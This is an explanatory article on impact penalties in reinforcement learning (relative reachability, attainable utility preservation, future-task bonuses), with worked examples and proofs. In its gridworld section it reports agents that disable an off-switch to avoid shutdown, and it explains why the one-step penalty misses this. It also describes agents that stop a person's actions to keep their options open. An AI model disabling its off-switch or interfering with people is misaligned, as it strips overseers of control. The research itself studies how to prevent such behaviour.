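# Impact penalties built on learned value functions in reinforcement learning

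## What an impact penalty is and why it needs value functions

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. An impact penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from this reward in proportion to how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require and that the reward does not account for.

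*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going round takes longer. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. Any disruption left off the list carries no penalty, so even a small saving of time is enough reason for the robot to cause it.

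*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and an impact penalty is a rough stand-in for it. The penalty rests on the assumption, which Amodei and colleagues share, that the present state of the world already partly reflects what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good.

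### States, values and learned estimates

A living room has ten squares, in two rows of five. A robot holding a box stands at one end of a row, and the kitchen door is three steps straight ahead. The direct path goes through a narrow gap beside a vase, and carrying the box through the gap knocks the vase over and breaks it. The detour through the other row takes five steps and leaves the vase standing.

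A *state*, s, is a full description of the situation. Here it consists of the robot's square and whether the vase is whole, which makes 20 states. In each state the robot picks one of five *actions*, a. It can move in one of four directions or take the *no-op*, which does nothing. The *transitions* are the rules that give the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, for each state and action. The *reward*, r, is 1 at the kitchen door, where the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies future reward once for every step of delay. Together, these form a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

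The *value function*, V(s), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. It is *optimal* when the agent acts as well as possible from then on. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value three steps from the door is 0.9³, or 0.729. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), gives the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. Heading for the gap has a Q-value of 0.729. The no-op delays the same walk by one step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656. The first step of the detour has a Q-value of 0.9⁵, or 0.590. These Q-values don't account for the vase, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest one goes through the gap.

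Each Q-value depends on the ones that come after it. The value of acting now is the reward now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation (where chance plays a part, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states). Q-learning turns it into a training rule. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, acts, observes where it ends up, and moves the entry for what it just did towards the right-hand side:

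Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far each update moves the entry. Suppose that α is 1 and the table starts at zero. Each trip along the same route then spreads the reward's effect back by one square. The robot's first arrival at the door raises only the entry for the last step, to 0.9. The second trip raises the entry for the step before it to 0.81, and the third raises the entry for the first step to 0.729. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the classical result that the entries of such a table converge on the optimal Q-values under suitable conditions, chiefly that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

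However, tables grow quickly. The living room needs 100 entries, but with ten breakable objects instead of one vase it would need 51,200. A robot that sees through a camera will almost never encounter exactly the same state twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) rejects separate estimates for each state as impractical, because nothing the agent learns about one state carries over to another, and replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state and returns a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights until these Q-values are close to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

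The network returns an estimate, and longer training does not necessarily make it exact. All states share the same weights, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. The training target also contains the network's own output, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the targets stay fixed. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) points out that every update also changes how the agent behaves, and therefore what data it learns from next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a common pitfall the belief that the guarantee for tables carries over to networks, and also warns that Q-values for untried actions stay wrong. For example, a robot that has always gone through the gap has hardly any data on the detour. An impact penalty computed from such values is a difference between estimates, so their errors can affect it.

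### Counting changes and preserving the way back

Impact penalties would not need value functions if a designer could measure impact directly from the state. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field and described the goal as an AI that achieves its task while doing as little else as possible, but they found this idea hard to formalise.

The obvious formula is the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described this as a very naive approach and warned that the result depends on how the designer describes the state. With one choice of features, a spinning fan is a constant environment, and with another it changes all the time. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) tried to get around the choice of features by using an enormous number of them. Its AI maximises its goal minus a scaled penalty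 for the difference between the world with the AI switched on and the world if it had never been switched on. The difference is measured over millions or billions of varied quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave all of these undisturbed, so the penalty is a reasonable safeguard against catastrophe, but it does little to prevent small side effects such as a broken vase.

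A small gridworld shows what goes wrong with penalties based on distance. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. A hidden score also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can push it out again. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for two routes. Pushing the box straight down into the corner earns 45 points but has a hidden score of 35, while taking a detour to push it sideways earns 43 on both measures. The box moves one square either way, so a penalty on changed features subtracts the same amount, x, from both routes. Since 45 − x is always more than 43 − x, the agent pushes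 the box into the corner however large the penalty is.

Distances are also symmetrical. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, pointed out that a distance-based penalty penalizes the agent as much for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one that was safe.

The two pushes differ in whether anyone can undo them, so reversibility is the natural next candidate. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a robot on two policies at once, one for doing the task and one for putting everything back. They also learned a value function for the second policy. When that function's value drops, the robot is about to enter a state it cannot return from, and it can abort. This value function already gauges harm, but it covers only one goal, returning to the start.

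Rewarding an agent for keeping one goal reachable, the return to its starting state, is not enough when the task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, noted that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would earn the same reward for reversibility, because the agent can't restore the original kitchen in either case. After the first egg, this reward gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage, which Krakovna called the "what the hell effect".

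The box grid has the same defect in a less obvious form. After pushing the box sideways the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state is gone whichever route it takes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested a penalty for making a comparison state unreachable. It reached its maximum of 1 on both routes, and the agent took the short one. It would also charge the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. (Comparison with the starting state has a further drawback: it gives the agent a reason to stop changes that it did not cause, such as a person eating a meal. That is a fault in the choice of baseline, and a better measure of impact does not remove it.)

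### Harm as lost ability

The solution is to consider many goals at once. Breaking a vase prevents any later goal that involves putting flowers in it, and burning a kitchen prevents far more goals than breaking an egg does. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) based their argument on how designers work. A designer writes a reward, watches the agent go wrong, and corrects the reward. If the agent has already wrecked the equipment, the correction comes too late. Nobody knows beforehand what the corrected reward will be, but an agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will probably be able to pursue the right one. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) started from the observation that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place.

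Both arguments depend on how well the agent could do at some goal if it started from a given state and did its best. The optimal value function measures this. For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for standing at the starting square with the vase whole. Before the accident, the value of that reward is between 0 and 1, depending on the agent's distance from the square. After the accident it is 0, and the drop measures the harm with respect to that one goal.

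It matters which goals remain possible, not just how many. Amodei and colleagues discussed a penalty on empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over its future state. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or leave it. An agent under such a penalty might even smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. According to Krakovna and colleagues, penalising a loss of empowerment instead does no better. If the agent destroys one object and replaces it with another, it may have as many options as before, so the penalty misses the loss of the first object.

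Relative reachability, the measure that they proposed in 2018, keeps track of every state separately. First they define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from x to y. This is exactly the optimal value function for a reward of 1 on reaching y and 0 otherwise, and the agent can compute it with the Bellman equation. If γ is 1, distance stops mattering, and R is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting to y. The penalty then compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, for instance the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing:

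d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula takes the amount of reachability that the agent has lost relative to the baseline, counts gains as zero, and averages over all states.

In the living room, with γ at 1, a robot that does nothing can still reach all 20 states. A robot that has broken the vase can reach only the ten in which the vase is broken, so d is 10/20, or 0.5. A robot on the detour can still reach all 20, so d is 0. The agent's total reward is the task reward minus β · d, where β is the penalty weight. The short cut was worth 0.729 − 0.590, or about 0.14, more than the detour, so if the agent receives the penalty once, when the vase breaks, a β of roughly 0.3 is enough to make it take the detour. A large enough reward for making an omelette still outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs,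 and setting fire to the kitchen now adds a further penalty.

With γ below 1, the measure also registers repairable damage. Suppose that mending the vase takes ten steps. Breaking it moves a state with the vase intact from two steps away to twelve, and at γ = 0.9 the reachability of that state falls from 0.81 to 0.28.

The measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the penalty grows little after the first few. If the room holds two vases, breaking one puts half of the states out of reach, and breaking both puts three quarters out of reach. In a room of a hundred, the penalty is above 0.999 by the tenth vase, and breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. This happens because the measure averages over all states with equal weight. Since people care about some states far more than others, Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, which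 people could supply through feedback. The measure would then depend on human preferences. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna discussed a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the spill matters if it was special. She thought that a measure probably could not be both useful and independent of what people value.

On the box grid, the measure works as intended. A box pushed into the corner can't be moved out, so every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable. Pushing it sideways makes far fewer states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with a Q-table for 10,000 episodes, tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, and kept the weight with the best hidden score for each penalty. Averaged over 20 runs, agents with relative reachability took the safe route almost perfectly. Agents with no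 penalty, or with the simple unreachability penalty, put the box in the corner. Choosing the weight this way helps any penalty, since there is no hidden score outside a test. But the unreachability penalty had the same advantage and failed at every weight.

The sum over all states makes the penalty hard to compute, because the agent needs R(x; y) for every pair of states to evaluate the penalty wherever it might go. Krakovna and colleagues kept these values in a table that at first listed each state as reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moved from s to s′, they updated every pair in which x leads to s and s′ leads to y, assuming that actions are deterministic. They used a perfect simulator to get the results of the no-op. The table has 400 pairs for the living room with one vase and about 105 million with ten breakable objects. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact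 measure is not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. Krakovna added that an agent does not know of all the states when its training begins.

### From low-impact proposals to learned values

Research on measuring impact began slowly. In a survey on the forum LessWrong, Barnett counted four papers in the five years or so after Stuart Armstrong first suggested the idea, and wrote that the pace picked up with relative reachability and *Conservative Agency*.

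*Conservative Agency* introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which does not require one goal per state. The designer supplies a small set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes their Q-values compared with the no-op. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward for every state. The future-task reward from 2020 uses goal states again, but replaces the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to reach them. Krakovna and colleagues estimated the values for all the goals with a single approximator that takes the goal as an input, so they did not need a separate entry for every pair of states.

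*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to a larger game world in which the agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. Even if each cell could only be on or off, there would be 2⁶²⁵ possible views, a number with 189 digits. No table can hold that many values, so the designer has to train a network to estimate them.

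## Writing the penalty as a change in attainable utility

Turner and colleagues write the AUP penalty in terms of n auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, and a Q-function, Qᵢ, for each. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the no-op. Both Q-values assume that the agent devotes itself entirely to reward i after this one step, whether it acted or waited. It never actually does so, and the Q-values only describe how well it could do if it had that task. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a gain in ability adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss. The no-op itself always has a penalty of zero.

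If the designer doubled every auxiliary reward, the penalty would double too, although the action would have the same effects as before. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total value that remains available after the no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then trains on the penalised reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the primary reward and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly R might be misspecified. SCALE must be positive because the penalty is divided by it, and it is positive when all the auxiliary rewards are. The auxiliary rewards do not have to include the true reward, and Turner and colleagues never deliberately included it in their experiments.

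### The vase in numbers

The Q-values in this example are invented. The robot in the living room has three auxiliary rewards, one each for standing by the window, displaying flowers and dusting the bookshelf. It is about to carry its box past the vase.

| Action | Window | Flowers | Bookshelf | PENALTY | Deduction at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping round the vase | 9.9 | 8.1 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
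| Breaking the vase | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |

Stepping round the vase takes the robot slightly further from the window and slightly nearer the flowers. The absolute values of these two changes add up to 0.2, though the changes would cancel out if the formula kept their signs. Breaking the vase leaves the robot with only a jug for the flowers, so the value for the flowers falls from 8 to 2. SCALE is 10 + 8 + 6, or 24, so the deduction is 0.67 × 0.2/24 for stepping round the vase and 0.67 × 6/24 for breaking it.

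The primary reward is still 1 at the kitchen door, but γ is now 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used. A reward that arrives two steps later is therefore worth about 0.008 less (1 − 0.996² ≈ 0.008). Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase to avoid that loss. With the penalty, breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 0.17. The detour replaces the one step that breaks the vase with three ordinary steps, which are also penalized. If each penalty is 0.006, the detour reduces the return by about 0.025 in total, including the delay, and the robot takes it.

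Only the flower reward responds to the breakage. The other two add nothing to the penalty for it but increase SCALE, which reduces the deduction. Suppose the designer adds 27 more rewards unrelated to the vase, each with a value of 6. SCALE rises to 186, and the deduction for breaking the vase falls to about 0.02. The robot still takes the detour because the penalties for ordinary steps also shrink, but the margin is much smaller.

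### Learning the values and the policy together

The agent has to learn these Q-values. The algorithm of Turner and colleagues keeps n + 1 tables, one for each auxiliary reward and one for the penalised reward R_AUP. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the entry for s and a in every table. Each auxiliary table uses its own reward, and the last table uses R_AUP, which the algorithm computes from the current auxiliary tables.

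A single step of experience can update all the tables because Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally, whatever the agent was trying to do when it gathered the data. The agent can therefore learn how well it could dust the bookshelf without ever being given that task, as long as it sometimes goes to the bookshelf.

With 30 auxiliary rewards, AUP needs 31 tables of 100 entries each for the living room with one vase, or 3,100 entries in total, compared with 400 pairs of states for relative reachability. But AUP's tables grow in proportion to the number of states, while the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. With ten breakable objects, AUP needs about 1.6 million entries and relative reachability about 105 million.

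Learning from experience also means that the flower table reflects the loss of the vase only after the agent has broken one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges that AUP affects only the trained policy, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes a fixed reward. R_AUP keeps changing during training, because it depends on auxiliary tables that are still wrong. Turner and colleagues prove that its table converges all the same, under these assumptions:

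- The numbers of states, actions and auxiliary rewards are finite, and γ is below 1.
- The agent never stops trying every action in every state, though it explores less and less.
- The step sizes shrink, but not too fast. Their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- SCALE converges to a positive number in every state.

The proof first shows that the auxiliary tables converge. Their rewards are fixed and do not depend on the penalty, so the usual convergence guarantee applies. PENALTY combines 2n entries from these tables, so once every entry is within ε/(2n) of its final value, PENALTY is within ε of its final value.

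The deduction is λ times PENALTY divided by SCALE. Let C be the smallest final value of SCALE in any state, and B the largest final value of PENALTY plus SCALE. If PENALTY and SCALE are both within e of their final values, and e is smaller than C, the deduction is off by at most λ · B · e / [C · (C − e)]. This bound goes to zero with e, so R_AUP converges. An error of δ in the reward at every step changes a Q-value by at most δ/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of those errors, so the last table also converges.

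The theorem does not give a rate of convergence or show whether the policy that is optimal for R_AUP avoids side effects, which depends on the auxiliary rewards and on λ. Turner and colleagues tested for side effects experimentally.

### Five gridworlds

The experiments used five small levels where the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. An episode lasts at most 20 steps and usually ends early if the agent reaches its goal. Options is the box grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and Turner and colleagues designed Correction. The last two columns compare an ordinary Q-learner with "model-free" AUP, which learns from experience alone, without a simulator for looking ahead.

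| Level | Task | Side effect | Q-learning without a penalty | Model-free AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Get past a crate to a goal | Pushing the crate into a corner | Fails | Passes |
| Damage | Get past a pacing person to a goal | Bumping into the person, who then disappears | Fails | Passes |
| Correction | Reach a goal, although an off-switch will end the episode after two steps | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails |
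| Offset | Push a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end | Putting the vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Reach a goal while a pallet moves towards a person | Stopping the pallet | Passes | Passes |

The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task. A hidden score counts this reward and subtracts 2 for the side effect, so completing the task safely scores 1 and completing it with the side effect scores −1. In Correction, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so its best score is 0, which it gets by letting the switch end the episode.

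The ordinary Q-learner passes Offset and Interference because it has no reason to touch the vase again or to get in the pallet's way. These two levels test whether a penalty introduces new faults, as some baselines do. The evidence that model-free AUP prevents harm therefore comes from Options and Damage.

Turner and colleagues generated each auxiliary reward by giving every state an independent random number between 0 and 1, so the rewards contain no information about crates or people. By default, they used 30 auxiliary rewards, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67. Each agent trained for 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000, then mostly followed its penalised Q-values, with some random actions. They then tested the policy that always takes the action with the highest penalised Q-value, and averaged performance over 50 trials. The step size was 1 throughout, which breaks the theorem's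 assumption that steps shrink. This probably matters little because the levels are deterministic, so smaller steps would have no randomness to average out.

When the discount factor γ is low, an auxiliary Q-value depends mostly on the squares next to the agent, so simply moving about incurs a large penalty. In Options, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and got worse closer to 1, because the auxiliary values then took more experience to learn. Only five auxiliary rewards were enough in Options. According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a blog post on these experiments, Options has considerably more states than the other levels and suffered most when there were few auxiliary rewards.

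Correction fails because the no-op's Q-value, Qᵢ(s, ∅), assumes that the agent waits for only one step and then does whatever is best for the auxiliary reward. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 in every state except shutdown. Disabling the switch at once secures this reward forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. If the agent waits for one step instead, its best next action is to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues calculate that the two values differ by only 1. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the difference would be 250.

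A version of AUP with a perfect simulator passes the level. It compares two cases, one where the agent acts and then waits for several steps, and one where it waits the whole time. By the end, the switch has shut the agent down in only one of them.

### Why random goals can work

Surprisingly, random rewards can protect a crate or a person. Turner and colleagues attribute this to correlations between optimal values across reward functions. In their everyday example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, although hiking has nothing to do with flying. If the optimal values for most goals rise and fall together, protecting the values for a few arbitrary goals will usually protect the value for the right one too.

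They take the result with five auxiliary rewards as support for such a correlation. Without it, they argue, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random rewards before one resembled "don't have side effects".

The penalty requires less of an auxiliary reward than this argument assumes. The reward only has to change in value when the harm occurs, so it does not have to resemble the true reward. If an auxiliary reward in the living room example assigns a random number to each of the 20 states, and travel time is ignored, the robot's best plan is to go to the state with the highest number and stay there. Breaking the vase makes ten of the states unreachable, so there is an even chance that the best state is one of them. With five random rewards, the chance that none of them changes in value is 1 in 32.

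The values in this example are correlated only because they all depend on the same set of reachable states. Success with five rewards shows that the harm in Options makes a good share of those states unreachable. It is much weaker evidence that values are correlated for harms in general, and the experiment did not measure the correlation directly.

The blog post considers a similar reading, in which AUP approximately preserves access to states. It infers that larger worlds would then need many more auxiliary rewards, perhaps exponentially more, to cover all the states. A later result casts doubt on that inference. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the auxiliary rewards as independent draws from some distribution, so that the average change in their Q-values is an estimate of the average over the whole distribution. If the rewards lie between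 0 and 1 and the Q-values are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same range, then for any one state and action

probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

This formula does not depend on the number of states, so with 30 auxiliary rewards the chance of being off by 0.25 or more is below 5 per cent in a world of any size. With five, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing, so the success in Options must come from something about the level itself.

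The quantity being estimated does depend on the size of the world. The highest of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1 is 20/21 on average, and the highest of ten is 10/11. In the living room, breaking the vase therefore lowers the attainable reward by about 4.5 per cent on average. At λ = 0.67 the deduction is 0.03, which is more than the 0.008 lost to delay by taking the detour.

A room with ten breakable objects has 10,240 states, and breaking one object still cuts off half of them. However, the best of the remaining 5,120 numbers is almost as high as the best of all 10,240. The attainable reward falls by about 0.01 per cent, the deduction is about 0.00007, and the robot breaks the object. Adding more random rewards of this kind doesn't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of a very small number. (Travel time would change the figures, since distant states are then worth less,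 but an agent with thousands of alternatives still loses little when half of them disappear.)

This simple model predicts that rewards made of independent random numbers will protect things well in tiny levels and badly in large ones. Nobody has tested that prediction directly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied AUP to the game SafeLife but replaced the random rewards with more structured ones, reasoning that the Q-functions for random rewards would take far too much experience to learn. A single structured reward worked better than four or eight, which surprised the researchers. They repeated the hypothesis that values are heavily correlated across rewards, without confirming it.

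Turner proves that the absolute change in Q-values, averaged over the distribution of auxiliary rewards, is at least as large as the change in the agent's average optimal value. This is because gains and losses can cancel in an average of signed changes but not in an average of absolute ones. In the invented example, the signed changes from stepping round the vase add up to 0 and the absolute changes to 0.2, while for breaking the vase both totals have a magnitude of 6. An action that greatly changes what the agent can do on average, such as shutdown, therefore can't have a small expected penalty.

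The guarantee does not cover harms that matter a lot to people but hardly affect the agent's abilities. An unrelated auxiliary reward adds nothing to the penalty for a harm if the agent's best plan for that reward is worth as much afterwards as before. If a reward depends only on where the robot stands, its value doesn't change when a vase breaks, unless the pieces block the robot's way. Even a random reward that depends on the vase doesn't reflect how much people value it, so on average random rewards penalise breaking an heirloom no more than breaking a cheap copy in the same place.

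The penalty can also miss distant side effects. A note added to the blog post in 2021 says that when an agent physically handles nearby objects, its side effects change its auxiliary values, but effects on the other side of the world may not. For example, a robot that will never enter the flat below can flood it without becoming less able to dust the bookshelf.

### How reversibility limits the penalty

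The correlation between values remains a conjecture, but there is a proven connection between the penalty and how easily the agent can undo an action. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* gives the following bound. Suppose the agent can get from state x to state y with certainty in k₁ steps, and back again in k₂ steps, and let k be the larger of the two. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

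|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

An agent in x can go to y in k₁ steps and act optimally from there. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so V(x) is at least γ^k₁ · V(y). No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step, so V(y) can exceed V(x) by at most (1 − γ^k₁)/(1 − γ). The same argument from y to x, with k₂ steps, bounds how far V(x) can exceed V(y) and completes the proof.

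At γ = 0.996, the highest possible value is 250. Two states one step apart can differ in value by at most 1, states ten steps apart by at most 9.8, and states a hundred steps apart by at most 83.

This is why AUP lets an agent move around. After a step to the next square, the agent is usually one step away from where the no-op would have left it, so no auxiliary value can change by more than 1 in 250. If the robot can mend a broken vase in ten steps and end up exactly where it would have been, breaking the vase reduces the attainable value for any goal, including the true one, by at most about 4 per cent of the maximum.

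The bound also gives a reason for the earlier proposal to keep the starting state reachable. If an agent can still return to the start in k steps, the value it can attain on any goal is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) lower than it was at the start. After an irreversible step, such as breaking an egg, the bound no longer applies.

Because this is an upper bound, it guarantees a small penalty for actions that are easy to undo, but not a large one for actions that are impossible to undo. If the agent can't undo an action, a value may fall by anything up to 250, or it may not change at all.

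Half of the proof also shows that the failure on Correction doesn't depend on which auxiliary rewards the designer picks. After one no-op, the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, so the value of waiting is at least γ times the value of disabling the switch now, for any auxiliary reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, disabling the switch can raise an auxiliary value above the value of waiting by at most 1 out of a possible 250. Adding auxiliary rewards or training longer can't make the one-step penalty reflect the full difference between staying on and being shut down.

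## Writing the penalty as lost reward on future tasks

AUP can use arbitrary auxiliary rewards, but the future-task reward depends on what people might want the agent to do next. Krakovna and colleagues model this as a sequence of two tasks in the same environment. The agent knows the reward for the current task but not for the next one. The second task starts in whatever state the environment was in when the first ended.

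The agent receives a bonus during the current task for the reward it could still earn on the next one. A side effect lowers this bonus, so the designer only has to define the tasks that might come next, rather than the side effects themselves. Krakovna and colleagues consider defining future tasks the simpler problem.

### The basic bonus

Each possible future task i has a single goal state, gᵢ. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other state earns 0. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal, so F(i) is 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. In state s, the agent receives the current task's reward plus

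bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ over i of F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

β is the penalty weight, and Vᵢ(s) is the optimal value of task i from s:

Vᵢ(s) = the expected value of γ^Nᵢ(s),

where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy takes to get from s to gᵢ. A goal that the agent can't reach has a value of 0. This is the same quantity as the reachability R(s; gᵢ) in relative reachability.

The factor D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. This follows from treating the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues after each step. The task therefore has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at any given step, and the future task begins where it stops.

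D also stops the bonus from affecting how quickly the agent finishes. Suppose the average of Vᵢ stays at a constant v and the task ends at step T. After discounting, the bonuses before the end add up to (1 − γᵀ) · β · v and the last one adds γᵀ · β · v, so the total is β · v for every T. If the agent received the full β · v at every step, it could collect more by never finishing.

Other designs must address this problem separately. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give the agent a similar bonus only when the task ends, and warn that the agent may avoid ending the task if the future values are negative. They prove that the optimal policy still finishes if γ is 1, every step of the task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state.

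In the living room, the shortcut past the vase was worth about 0.14 more than the detour at γ = 0.9. If we ignore travel time in the future tasks, the average of Vᵢ is 1 while the vase is whole and 0.5 once it is broken. Breaking the vase at step k therefore lowers the total bonus by 0.5 · β · 0.9ᵏ. The robot passes the vase within three steps, so it loses at least 0.36 · β, and β = 0.4 is enough to make it take the detour.

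The reversibility reward is a special case in which the starting state is the only possible goal. A uniform F includes the starting state among many other goals, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that their bonus penalises every side effect that the reversibility reward penalises.

Real tasks often have several parts, but Krakovna and colleagues expect goals with a reward of either 0 or 1 to be enough, because complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

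Goal states also work better than AUP's random rewards in large worlds. With random rewards, breaking one of ten objects hardly lowered the attainable value, because another state was almost as good. With a goal state, no other state earns any reward. Breaking one object makes half of the 10,240 goals unreachable, so the average of Vᵢ falls from 1 to 0.5, as it does in the room with one vase.

This also answers a referee's objection, in the published reviews of Krakovna and colleagues, that a robot walking through a museum would need a separate future task for each statue. Every goal state specifies the condition of every statue, and any given statue is whole in half of the states. If the agent draws ten goals at random, the chance that none of them requires that statue to be whole is 1 in 1,024.

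Another referee suspected that the agent would never use eggs for breakfast, because it might need them for a cake later. As with the omelette, a large enough reward for breakfast outweighs the lost bonus, so the objection holds only for tasks with small rewards. If a designer sets β for an important task and never changes it, the agent may refuse a minor task that uses anything up.

### Why the basic bonus rewards interference

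The basic bonus falls whenever a goal becomes unreachable, whether or not the agent caused it. If a person is about to eat a meal, every goal that involves the uneaten food will soon become unreachable, so the agent can keep its bonus high by taking the food away.

Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Let π′ be a *baseline policy*, which represents the default course of action, such as always taking the no-op. The agent should depart from π′ only to complete its current task. To find out whether the bonus gives it any other reason to do so, they set the task reward to zero everywhere and calculate what a policy π earns from the bonus alone:

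W_π(s₀) = the expected value of Σ over k of γᵏ · bonus(s_k)

Here s₀ is the initial state and s_k is the state after k steps. The bonus creates an *interference incentive* if some policy has a higher W than π′.

The smallest example has two states. In x₀ a dish is on the table, and in x₁ a person has eaten it. Action a lets the person eat, which permanently moves the world from x₀ to x₁. Action b stops the person, which keeps the world in x₀. The baseline policy always takes a.

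From x₀ the agent can reach both goals. The value is 1 for x₀, where it already is, and γ for x₁, which is one step away. From x₁ the values are 0 for x₀ and 1 for x₁. Neither state ends the task, so the agent receives (1 − γ) · β times the average value at every step, and the factor 1 − γ cancels when the discounted bonuses are added up. The two policies earn

- always a: bonus(x₀) + γ · β · F(1)
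- always b: bonus(x₀) + γ · β · [F(0) + γ · F(1)]

Stopping the person therefore earns more whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ at 0.95, the agent resists the default course unless x₁ is at least 20 times as likely as x₀ to be the next goal. If the two goals are equally likely, letting the person eat earns 0.475 · β after the first step, and stopping the person earns 0.926 · β. The incentive appears for nearly every choice of F, including the uniform distribution.

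### Paying only for goals that both agents can reach

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary *reference agent* that follows the baseline policy. After T steps the real agent is in state s and the reference agent is in s′. (The reference agent starts from the beginning of the episode, whereas AUP takes the no-op from the agent's previous state.) Both agents then head for the same goal by the best route. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward of 1 comes only when both are there. The value of the future task becomes

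Vᵢ(s, s′) = the expected value of γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

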